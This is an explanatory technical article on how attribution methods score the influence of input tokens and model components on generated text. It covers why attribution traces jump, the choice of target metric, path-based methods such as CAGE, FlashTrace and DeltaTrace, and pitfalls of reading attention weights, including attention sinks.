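# Reliability of attribution methods for tracing how language models generate text

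## What an attribution trace is and why it can jump

Attribution methods score how much each part of a language model's input, or of its internal machinery, contributed to the text the model produced. A high score for a word in the prompt means that, by that method's measure, the word had a large effect on the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes typical uses, such as checking whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, or finding the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer.

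Language models write text one small piece at a time, so an analyst can compute the scores afresh for every piece. The resulting series is an attribution trace. Sometimes the trace jumps. For example, a word in the prompt may score near zero for several steps and then dominate the next one. The jump may mean that the model began to work differently inside at that step, but it can also have three other causes. Understanding them requires a rough idea of what happens inside the model at each step.

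### How a language model produces one token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they usually work from left to right. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) also calls this causal or autoregressive modelling. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The model runs again with the chosen token added to the input.

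In Nguyen's example, the prompt is *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and the model answers *Le chien est noir*. The answer takes four steps if each French word counts as one token, though real tokenisers may split them.

| Step | Input | Token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompt | Le |
| 2 | prompt + Le | chien |
| 3 | prompt + Le chien | est |
| 4 | prompt + Le chien est | noir |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at the four steps. With $x$ for the prompt:

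$$P(\text{Le} \mid x) \cdot P(\text{chien} \mid x, \text{Le}) \cdot P(\text{est} \mid x, \text{Le chien}) \cdot P(\text{noir} \mid x, \text{Le chien est})$$

Every generated token except the last is therefore an output at one step and part of the input at later steps. "Chien", for example, is an output at step 2 and part of the input at steps 3 and 4.

Within a single step, the model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers known as its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token's position. The model then passes the streams through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron), and all of these read from the stream, compute something and add the result back:

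$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream after the attention heads have added their output. Applied across all the layers, the equation makes the final stream equal to the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP layers added. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this additivity as central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts. The split is not entirely clean, because the equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream, and because the terms of the sum depend on one another, since a late MLP layer computes its term from what earlier heads added.

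Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position $t$ a head computes a query vector from the stream, compares it with a key vector at every position up to $t$, and turns the matches into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. It then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the average into the stream. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* puts the operation compactly, and with slightly simplified notation *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives:

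$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O, \qquad A_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $a_t$ is the head's contribution, $A_{t,i}$ the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$, $d_{\text{head}}$ the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ a matrix of learned output weights. The sum stops at $t$, so a head never reads from later positions. It follows that when a new token joins the input, the streams at all the earlier positions stay as they were, and the new computation takes place at the new token's own position.

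MLP layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues associate them mainly with transforming information and retrieving stored facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function, which also produces the attention weights, turns them into probabilities:

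$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. If "noir" had a logit of 6, "blanc" (white) a logit of 4, and no other token mattered, "noir" would have a probability of about 0.88. The model makes this prediction at the position of "est", the last token it has so far. One step earlier it predicted "est" at the position of "chien". Neighbouring entries in a trace thus describe computations at two different positions, although both draw on the same prompt.

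### From scores to a trace

An attribution is a score for how much an input token or an internal component contributed to a chosen output quantity, called the target. A common target is the logit of the token the model has just produced. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure or alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a learned feature (a pattern of internal activity that researchers have tied to a concept).

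There are three main ways to obtain the scores.

- An analyst can read the attention weights, since each head already assigns a number to every position from which it draws. The numbers come free with the model's ordinary run, but they describe one head in one layer and not the whole route from input to output.
- An analyst can take gradients, which measure how steeply the target would rise or fall if an input embedding changed very slightly. Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, averages such slopes along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one.
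- An analyst can intervene, by deleting a token or overwriting an internal activation, and record how far the target moves. In activation patching the replacement value comes from a second run of the model, usually on an altered prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that any method that explains a classifier can also explain one generated token, because each step of generation is a classification problem with the vocabulary as the set of classes. The model weights are the same at every step. For the token at position $t$, the method returns a list of scores $(s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$, one for each token before it. Walker and Ewetz stack these lists into what they call an attribution table, with one row for each generated token.

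An attribution trace is such a table read downwards. The column for "black" contains four scores, which record how much that word contributed to "Le", "chien", "est" and "noir". The columns for generated tokens start later, so "chien" has no score until step 3. A trace of components is similar, but every row has the same length because the model has the same heads and MLP layers at every step. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) describes the full procedure, in which the analyst repeats the attribution for each target token and treats both the original prompt and the tokens generated so far as possible sources.

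Scores of this kind show what the model used but reveal little about how the model used it. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, stresses this limit for scores on input tokens. The "how" is the mechanism, meaning the components and interactions that cause a given output behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. In the standard example, many models use two attention heads to predict C after the sequence A B C A B. One head records at each position which token came just before it. The other uses these records to find the token that followed the first B, and raises the logit of C. An attribution to input tokens might show only that the earlier B and C mattered.

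So a trace can miss a real change in mechanism, if two different circuits give "black" the same score, and it can also jump when the circuit hasn't changed, because one circuit could score "black" very differently at neighbouring tokens. Circuits are also difficult to follow from token to token. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain one specific token, and that it remains hard to summarise a computation that unfolds over many tokens. To compare "est" with "noir", a researcher would typically have to find two circuits separately and then decide whether their differences are real.

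### Four explanations of a jump

Suppose the scores for "black" over the four steps are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70. The trace jumps between "est" and "noir".

**The output being explained changed.** At step 3 the target was the logit of "est", and at step 4 it is the logit of "noir". "Est" translates "is" and "noir" translates "black", so a sound method should give "black" little credit for "est" and a lot for "noir". A model that always finds the next untranslated word and translates it would produce the same jump without any change in its mechanism. Nguyen argues that, in general, an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies the model score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process of generation and the features that can receive credit. A trace that always explains the latest token changes the output to explain at every step. An analyst can avoid this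 by following one quantity throughout, such as the logit of "noir" at all four steps, though the model had little reason to consider "noir" at step 1.

**The input changed.** At step 4 the input includes "est", which it lacked at step 3. The new token can receive some of the attribution itself, and it can also change how older tokens influence the output. "Dog" is a clearer example of this than "black". French adjectives agree in gender with their nouns, so the model must write "noir" rather than the feminine "noire" because "chien" is masculine. Before the model has written anything, it can get that gender only from "dog". Once "Le" and "chien" are in the input, it can get the gender from them. The score for "dog" may then drop sharply even though "dog" still determines the gender, because its influence now passes through the French words. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also distinguishes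 direct effects from effects through intermediate generated tokens.

Walker and Ewetz object to the common practice of counting only the prompt's direct effects, and instead multiply scores along each path. If "chien" receives 0.5 of the credit for "noir", and "dog" received 0.8 of the credit for "chien", then "dog" receives 0.4 of the credit for "noir" through that path. They present this as a structured abstraction, not a literal account of the model's computation. The method also requires discarding negative scores and rescaling each row to sum to one. Rescaling can by itself change a trace. If a new token takes 0.3 of a row and the others keep their proportions, a word's score of 0.70 drops to 0.49.

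A trace can jump because **the mechanism changed**, meaning that different components of the model caused the output at the two steps, even though the weights stayed the same. For example, the model may have written "est" using components that handle French grammar, since a verb should follow the singular subject and the English sentence hardly matters. It may then have written "noir" using heads that fetch information from "black" and MLP layers that turn an English adjective into a French one. Analysts usually hope for this explanation, but a shift of focus is not always a change of mechanism. A head that draws on "is" at one step and on "black" at the next may be performing the same operation on a different word. An analyst who counts that as a new mechanism will find one at nearly every token.

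**The measurement is unstable.** The score can change even when nothing relevant has changed. Some methods mask tokens at random, so a second run with different random choices gives somewhat different scores for the same "noir". Others depend on a setting the analyst must choose, such as the neutral reference input in integrated gradients. Gradients can also fall close to zero where the model's response is flat, so an important token can seem to drop out of the trace and then return. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that some react to input changes that have no effect on the model. The noise floor is the variation that remains when nothing relevant has changed. If repeated measurements of the score for "black" at step 4 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, the difference between 0.10 and 0.70 would be no reason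 to look for a cause inside the model.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they are not equally likely at the outset. In an ordinary trace, the target and the input change at every step, whether or not the mechanism does. A jump alone is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed, even if the jump is large and recurs when the measurement is repeated. Repetition tests only for random instability. Stronger evidence requires control experiments that hold the target or the input constant, or that change them without disturbing the mechanism.

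### Abrupt change during training is a separate matter

Much of the literature on sudden change in language models concerns training, when the model's weights are still being adjusted. Researchers compare copies of the model saved during training and look for short intervals in which an ability or an internal structure appears. They often call these events phase transitions. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations, and warn that behaviour and representations need not shift at the same time or equally abruptly.

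The horizontal axis of a trace over generated tokens is position in one piece of text rather than stage of training, and the model's weights are the same at every position. Evidence that the two-head circuit for repeated sequences formed suddenly during training would not show whether the finished model switches to that circuit suddenly, gradually or not at all in the middle of a sentence.

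## Choosing what to explain at each token

Before running any attribution method, an analyst has to decide which quantity the scores should explain and whether to explain the same quantity at every token. The analyst must also decide how to put scores from different steps on one scale, what text the model reads during the measurement, and whether to count influence that reaches a token through earlier generated tokens. Any of these choices can create or hide a jump in a trace, regardless of the method.

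### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

Take a model that is choosing between two answers, A and B. The target could be the probability of A, the natural logarithm of that probability, or the logit difference, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B. If no other token matters, the softmax reduces to the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = z_A - z_B$$

Now let $d$ rise by exactly 1 at each generated token, from −4 to 4.

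| Token | $d$ | $p$ | $\log p$ | Slope of $p$: $p(1-p)$ | Slope of $\log p$: $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.197 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.197 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
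| 9 | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The model moves towards A at a constant rate, but the probability of A appears to jump. It rises slowly to 0.12, climbs to 0.88 over the next four tokens, and then levels off.

Gradient scores exaggerate the effect. Suppose a word $x$ in the prompt has the same influence on $d$ at all nine tokens. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}$$

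With probability as the target, the word's score at token 5 is about 14 times its score at either end, so the trace has a sharp peak. With log-probability, the score falls by a factor of about 55 from the first token to the last, so the word seems to lose its influence. With the logit difference, the trace is flat, which is correct in this example.

Probability can also hide a real jump. If $d$ rose from 4 to 8 in one step, $p$ would rise only from 0.982 to 0.9997, which is hard to see on a plot. Probability is still the right target for someone who wants to know how likely the model was to write A, and for that purpose the steep middle section is a real change. But the steepness is not evidence that the model began to compute its answer differently.

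Probability has a second drawback when the analyst wants to divide credit among components. Imagine two attention heads that each add 2 to a logit difference of −4. Either one alone would raise the probability by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.48, so their separate effects on probability don't add up to the joint effect. Their effects on the logit do, as long as the final normalisation stays fixed. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a detector for false statements in answers that models write from retrieved documents. It measures the probability of the next token before and after each attention block and each MLP layer, and these changes sum exactly to the final probability. The effects of individual heads within an attention block don't sum this way, so it splits the block's total among its heads in proportion to the exponential of each head's logit contribution.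 This preserves the total but gives every head in a block the same sign, including any head that lowered the token's logit.

Log-probability is convenient for longer stretches of text because the product of the token probabilities becomes a sum. The log-probability of A minus the log-probability of B equals the logit difference, $z_A - z_B$, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. Unlike the logit difference, a single logit can change when the model's behaviour does not. For example, adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary would raise the logit of "noir" by 5 but leave every token's probability unchanged. The logit difference is therefore usually the safest of these targets for questions about mechanism. The same considerations apply to the choice of metric in activation patching.

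### Moving and fixed targets

Attribution with a moving target explains each token as the model produces it, first "Le", then "chien", and so on. Attribution with a fixed target explains the same contrast at every token, such as the logit of "noir" minus the logit of "blanc".

The moving target suits someone who wants to know where each piece of an answer came from. Its weakness is that different kinds of words normally draw on different sources. Lu and colleagues found raw scores insufficient because a large contribution from the MLP layers is ordinary for a word like "of" but suspicious for a name, so they grouped the scores by part of speech before looking for anomalies. Such grouping also helps with a trace, since a jump in attribution between two nouns in similar positions is more informative than one between an article and a noun.

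A contrast also needs a second token, and the choice of that token affects which parts of the text should receive credit. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes contrastive explanations as identifying the tokens that explain why a model preferred one prediction over another. If the other prediction is "blanc", the contrast is about colour, and "black" should receive most of the credit. If it is "noire", the contrast is about grammatical gender, and the credit should go to "dog" or "chien", even though the model, text and position are the same. An analyst who always contrasts the produced token with the runner-up will therefore see the attributions jump whenever the runner-up changes from one kind of alternative to another.

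A fixed contrast removes that source of jumps, but at some positions the contrast has little effect on the output. Just before "Le", for example, "noir" and "blanc" may each have a probability below one in ten thousand, so even an abrupt change in their logit difference barely affects what the model writes. Plotting the combined probability of the two candidates next to the difference shows where the model is likely enough to write one of them for the contrast to matter. One can also add the same short phrase, such as "The answer is", after every prefix of the text and measure A against B there. This makes the positions comparable, but the trace then describes what the model would answer if interrupted, which can differ from what shaped the next word of its actual text.

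### Scores as shares of a growing context

Many methods report shares rather than raw scores. Once Walker and Ewetz have discarded negative scores and rescaled the row, token $j$ has the share

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\max(s_{t,j},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{t,k},\,0)}$$

of the credit for token $t$. The denominator runs over everything the model has read so far, and that grows with every token. Suppose "black" has a raw score of 2 at every step, the rest of the prompt scores 2 in total, and each generated token becomes a new source with a score of 1. The share of "black" then goes 0.50, 0.40, 0.33, 0.29, a steady decline during which nothing about "black" has changed.

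Shares also omit the size of the raw scores. If the raw scores at one step are 2.0 and 1.0, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33. If the scores at the next step are 0.02, 0.01 and −0.05, clipping the negative score to zero and rescaling gives 0.67 and 0.33 again. In the second case, the positive scores may be noise, and the shares leave out the largest effect, which was negative.

Normalising is still useful because methods that multiply scores along paths can become unstable without it. Walker and Ewetz tested this on 100 questions by deleting highly scored prompt sentences and measuring the area under the curve of the remaining output probability, where a lower area means more faithful scores. With perturbation scores on Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the area was 0.186 with normalised shares, 0.212 with clipping alone and 0.214 with raw scores. They conclude that relaxing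 the constraints consistently hurts, but the benefit seems to depend on which base scores are used. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, clipping alone did slightly better than full normalisation, at 0.346 against 0.351.

To compare steps, an analyst should keep each row's raw total alongside the shares. Ratios between two prompt tokens' shares also help, because a growing denominator cancels out. In the example above, "black" and the rest of the prompt stay equal throughout.

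Scores can also keep their natural units. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence marker, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. It divides exactly this difference among the tokens, with positive scores for support and negative ones for opposition. It does this by using the slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at a single point. In the logistic example, the gradient of the probability at $d = 4$ is 0.018, which would predict a change of only 0.14 over the 8 units from −4 to 4. The slope between the endpoints is 0.12, which recovers the actual change of 0.96. The total can vary from step to step, so it is small when replacing the tokens has little effect. The scores still depend on the replacement, however, and a different marker could change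 the difference being divided.

### Replaying a text and sampling a new one

Analysts usually compute a trace after the model has finished generating the text. They feed the complete text back in and score each token given the ones before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. Lu and colleagues point out that because attention heads use no information from later positions, a single pass recovers the internal states for every step, without generating the text again.

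The distinction matters once the analyst changes the prompt. Suppose "dog" becomes "table" in the translation example. In a replay, the model reads the new prompt followed by the old words *Le chien est*, and it will probably still rank "noir" above "noire" because "chien" is masculine. If the model writes a fresh answer, it should produce *La table est noire*. The prompt's noun appears to have little effect on the adjective's gender in the replay, but appears to determine it in the fresh sample. Both results are correct, because the replay measures the noun's effect with the intermediate words held fixed, while the fresh sample also includes its effect on those words.

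With replay, position 4 refers to the same token in both runs. Fresh samples can differ in length and wording, so the analyst has to align them and needs many of them to average out chance. But replay can create text that the model would rarely produce, such as a French sentence about a dog after an English sentence about a table, and the model's response to the mismatch can affect the scores.

Chance also affects a replayed text. If the decoding rule picked a token with a probability of 0.05, an attribution can explain why the token had that probability but not why it was drawn. With a moving target, an unlikely draw can produce a jump that reflects only the random number generator, and the words that follow then build on it.

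Some analysts replay a text through a model that didn't generate it, usually because they can't access the internals of the one that did. Tang and colleagues do this with conversations by GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, using the attention of open models instead. They report that attribution methods ranked in the same order as when a model processed its own text. This supports using a substitute model to find which earlier passages contain the relevant information. It is much weaker support for using one to study mechanism, because a jump in the trace occurred in the substitute, and the original model may have done something else at that token.

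### Direct influence and influence through generated tokens

A direct score leaves out a prompt word's influence through the text between it and the token being explained. This omission is serious for long outputs. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 3 8B to find several facts scattered through a long text, either answering immediately or reasoning in writing first. They then explained the final answer with AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through the layers. The written reasoning received roughly 80 percent of the total score, rising to over 90 percent as it grew longer. The top tenth of prompt tokens included 26 percent of the relevant ones when the model answered immediately, but less than 10 percent when it reasoned first. The reasoning's large share of the score can't explain this drop, because Pan and colleagues ranked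 only the prompt tokens, and scaling all their scores equally would not change their order.

Multiplying shares along paths, as Walker and Ewetz propose, addresses the problem. They introduced the method in December 2025 as CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). With $P$ prompt tokens and the normalised shares $A$ from above, the total influence on token $t$ is

$$y_t = A_{t,:} + \sum_{i=P+1}^{t-1} A_{t,i}\, y_i$$

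The first term is the direct influence. The sum adds, for each earlier generated token $i$, the total influence on $i$ multiplied by the influence of $i$ on $t$. For all tokens together this gives

$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $A^2$ covers paths with one intermediate token, $A^3$ paths with two, and so on. The series ends because no token influences an earlier one. Anyone implementing the method should note that the paper also writes the sum with the direct row $A_{i,:}$ in place of $y_i$. Taken literally, that version stops at paths with one intermediate token, so the rows need updating in order from the first generated token to the last.

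Some invented shares for the translation example, leaving out "Le" and most of the prompt, show the difference.

| Token explained | dog | black | chien | est |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chien | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| est | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| noir | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The direct trace for "dog" is 0.80, 0.20, 0, which seems to show that the model stopped using the word. The total for "est" is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.84$, and the total for "noir" is $0 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.84 = 0.48$, so the trace of totals is 0.80, 0.84, 0.48. If the analyst used only direct rows in the sum, "dog" would get 0.42 for "noir", and the prompt shares would add up to 0.92 instead of 1, because the sum would omit the path from "noir" through "est" and "chien".

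Multiplying the shares relies on the strong assumption that each token passes on its influences in proportion to their shares. In the table, "black" contributed 0.2 to "chien" and "chien" contributed 0.5 to "noir", so "black" receives 0.1 of the credit for "noir" by way of "chien". But "chien" may have affected only the gender of "noir", and "black" may have had no effect on that gender. Shares measure how much one token influenced another, not which information passed between them, so their product can credit a word for influence it did not have along that path.

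Recursion can also spread a measurement error. If instability in the base method swaps the first row, "dog" gets 0.2 of the credit for "chien" and "black" gets 0.8. The totals for "dog" then become 0.20, 0.36 and 0.14, so one bad row makes all three entries wrong. A direct trace would show a single odd value, but the trace of totals would look like a lasting shift towards "black", which an analyst might mistake for a change of mechanism.

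CAGE has done well in its reported tests. Walker and Ewetz applied it to five base methods and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared it with summing the direct scores. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons and improved this measure by 40 percent on average. Most of the gain came from methods that delete or replace parts of the input. Perturbation scores on Qwen 3 4B rose from 0.191 to 0.442, while integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B went from 0.582 to 0.580. The measure also favours an even spread of credit, and adding up many paths tends to spread credit whether or not the paths are real.

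The deletion tests are stronger evidence, since they check the scores against the model's behaviour. CAGE did better in every comparison, with average improvements between 11 and 16 percent depending on the dataset. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The tests worked on whole sentences and used one ranking for a complete output, so they don't show whether the scores change at the right token.

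FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, is an alternative for long texts. They criticise CAGE for working at the level of sentences and for its cost, which comes from running the base method separately for each generated token. FlashTrace treats a whole span as one target. It adds up the internal vectors of the tokens in the span to get $Y_S$, adds up what source token $j$ contributed to them to get $Z_S$, and scores the source by

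$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert Y_S\rVert_1 - \lVert Y_S - Z_S\rVert_1\big)$$

which is how much the target vector would shrink without that contribution ($\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values). The method is fast because the vector a source sends through an attention head is the same for every receiving position, apart from the attention weight. The weights can therefore be summed first and the expensive vector operation done once per source.

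The first pass explains the final answer and divides the credit between the prompt and the model's reasoning. A second pass explains the reasoning, weighting each of its tokens by the credit it received in the first. If $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt scores from the two passes and $\rho_0$ is the fraction of credit the reasoning received in the first, the result is $w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)}$. More passes are possible, but Pan and colleagues stop after the second. If the reasoning received 0.9 of the credit in the first pass and 0.8 in the second, the prompt would receive $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, and the remaining 0.72 would stay unassigned.

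FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to trace a 5,000-token target, while the fastest alternative that Pan and colleagues tested took more than 38 minutes. On a set of multi-step questions, a version that traces every reasoning token separately was somewhat more faithful than FlashTrace, with a deletion score of 0.116 against 0.128 (lower is better), but it took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. FlashTrace's approximation did poorly when the model had to retrieve eight items at once. In that test, the tenth of prompt tokens it ranked highest contained only 7.5 percent of the relevant ones.

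Researchers still dispute whether a few passes are enough. *Tracing the Evidence* gives an example from a model that reads images, in which the relevant patch showed an officer's cap. Direct scores ranked it 164th of 176 patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd. The paper's formula for summing over all paths is nearly the same as CAGE's, but adds a weight for path length. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with several turns, where direct attribution recovered 11 to 38 percent of the original sources and recursive attribution recovered 82 to 94 percent. Language models wrote most of that benchmark's reference answers, which record where information came from, not necessarily what caused the output.

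DeltaTrace instead makes the reasoning part of the target, so a prompt word gets credit for every reasoning token it made more likely, and no recursion is needed. Liang and colleagues report better (lower) deletion scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, for example 0.232 against 0.349 on maths problems, while FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that ask for several items by name. The comparison somewhat favours DeltaTrace, because the deletion test measures the probability of the full response and DeltaTrace divides up the logarithm of that probability.

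In their standard forms, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace each return one set of scores for a whole response, so neither produces a trace. An analyst can instead apply either method to one generated token at a time. FlashTrace would still follow influence back through the earlier text, but it explains the size of an internal vector, so it can't show why the model favored one token over another. DeltaTrace could explain the token's log-probability, but with the earlier words held fixed, it would leave out the influence that passed through them.

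## Reading attention weights from token to token

Attention weights are the cheapest material for a trace, since every run of the model produces them anyway. A head at position $t$ obtains its weights $A_{t,i}$ by applying the softmax to raw scores for how well its query matches each key. Researchers call these scores attention logits:

$$e_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

In the translation example, one head's trace for "black" is the series of weights $A_{t,\text{black}}$ at each position $t$ in the text. The model predicts "noir" from the position of "est", so the weight for "noir" is in the row for "est". Pairing each row with the token at its own position shifts the whole trace by one step, so a jump appears one token too early.

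### What a weight leaves out

Position $i$ adds $A_{t,i}\,v_i W_O$ to the head's output, where $A_{t,i}$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ the value vector and $W_O$ the output matrix. The size of this contribution depends on both the weight and the length of $v_i W_O$. Suppose a head gives "black" a weight of 0.1 and an opening quotation mark a weight of 0.6, while their vectors $v_i W_O$ have lengths of 10 and 0.5. "Black" then adds a vector of length 1.0 and the quotation mark adds one of length 0.3, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector accounts for this, but even a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the target.

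The head's output then joins the residual stream, where later heads and MLP layers can amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. The head's input is also mixed. By the middle layers, the stream at the position of "black" includes information that earlier heads copied there from other words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone.

The weights also do not depend on which output is being explained. They are the same whether the question is why the model produced "noir" rather than "blanc" or "noir" rather than "noire", although the two explanations should credit different words. And because no weight is negative, a word that lowered the logit of "noir" can look the same as one that raised it.

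Models also have many attention heads. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 512, with 32 in each of its 16 layers. Analysts often average over them. If one head moved all its weight onto "black" in a single step and the others stayed the same, the average weight on "black" would rise by only 0.002. A plot of that one head would show the switch clearly. But the analyst would have 512 plots to choose from, and at almost any token, some of them will show a jump.

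### Attention sinks

Many heads place most of their weight on one token that contributes little content, often the first in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *EpiKV* (2026), a paper on saving memory during generation, sinks absorb weight regardless of their content, which makes attention a noisy proxy for importance. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation for sinks. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its logit is close to the largest possible for vectors of those lengths.

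Because the weights in a row sum to one, any change in the sink's weight rescales all the others. In the invented numbers below, only the first token's logit changes, falling by 0.75.

| Step | First token (sink) | black | dog | all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The sink loses about a twentieth of its weight, and every other weight doubles. In general, if the sink's weight changes from $s$ to $s'$ and the other logits stay the same, each of the other weights is multiplied by $(1-s')/(1-s)$. A fall from 0.95 to 0.50 would multiply them by ten, and a trace of "black" alone would show that jump but not the fall in the sink's weight.

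Whether that jump is an artefact depends on the question. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head really does write twice as much of "black" into the stream at step 4. But it has not begun to prefer "black" to "dog". The ratio of two weights shows this, since here too the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{A_{t,i}}{A_{t,j}} = \exp(e_{t,i} - e_{t,j})$$

It is therefore better to plot the sink's weight separately and to compare content words with one another by the logarithm of this ratio.

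In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) found a false jump in attention when they measured how it falls with distance, averaging over all layers and heads. In Llama 3.2 1B, a token 95 positions back received 13 percent of the weight of a token 5 positions back, but a token 100 positions back received 367 percent, a 29-fold rise. At exactly that distance, their sampling scheme had landed on the beginning of the text, where the attention sink is. They saw the same anomaly in two other models and excluded the distance from their analysis. The jump was easy to spot because it occurred at a single round number, but a sink whose weight drifts during generation would be harder to recognise.

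### How weights change between steps

During generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. As *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes, each step computes a query, key and value only for the new token. The key for "black" therefore stays the same in every head, and the attention weight on "black" can change for only three reasons: the query is new, "black" is one position further away, and the other terms in the denominator have changed.

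Yang and colleagues use this to work out when attention should be stable. Their analysis covers models with rotary position encoding, a common scheme that splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and turns the arrow by an angle that grows with distance. Apart from the constant scale factor, the attention logit becomes

$$e_{t,i} = \sum_m \lVert q_t^{(m)} \rVert\, \lVert k_i^{(m)} \rVert \cos\!\big(\phi_{t,i}^{(m)} + (i-t)\,\theta_m\big), \qquad \theta_m = c^{-2m/d}$$

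where $\phi_{t,i}^{(m)}$ is the angle between query and key in pair $m$, $d$ is the length of the vectors and $c$ is a large constant. Low-numbered pairs turn quickly and high-numbered pairs slowly.

Their theorem on stability has three conditions. Consecutive queries differ by a distance $\varepsilon$ that is small, the keys stay fixed, and one slowly turning pair dominates the sum. The logit of each old token then changes little from one step to the next. With $w_m = \lVert q_t^{(m)} \rVert \lVert k_i^{(m)} \rVert$ and $r_m$ for the length of the shorter of the two query arrows, the proof gives the bound

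$$|e_{t+1,i} - e_{t,i}| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_m \lVert k_i^{(m)} \rVert + \frac{\pi}{2}\,\varepsilon \sum_m \frac{w_m}{r_m} + \sum_m w_m |\theta_m|$$

The first term allows for a change in the query's length, the second for a change in its direction, and the third for the extra rotation. The third remains even if the query doesn't change. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, which can cut its contribution from its maximum to 54 percent of that in a single step. In Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the slowest pair turns by about a millionth of a radian per token. The theorem therefore requires a slow pair to dominate.

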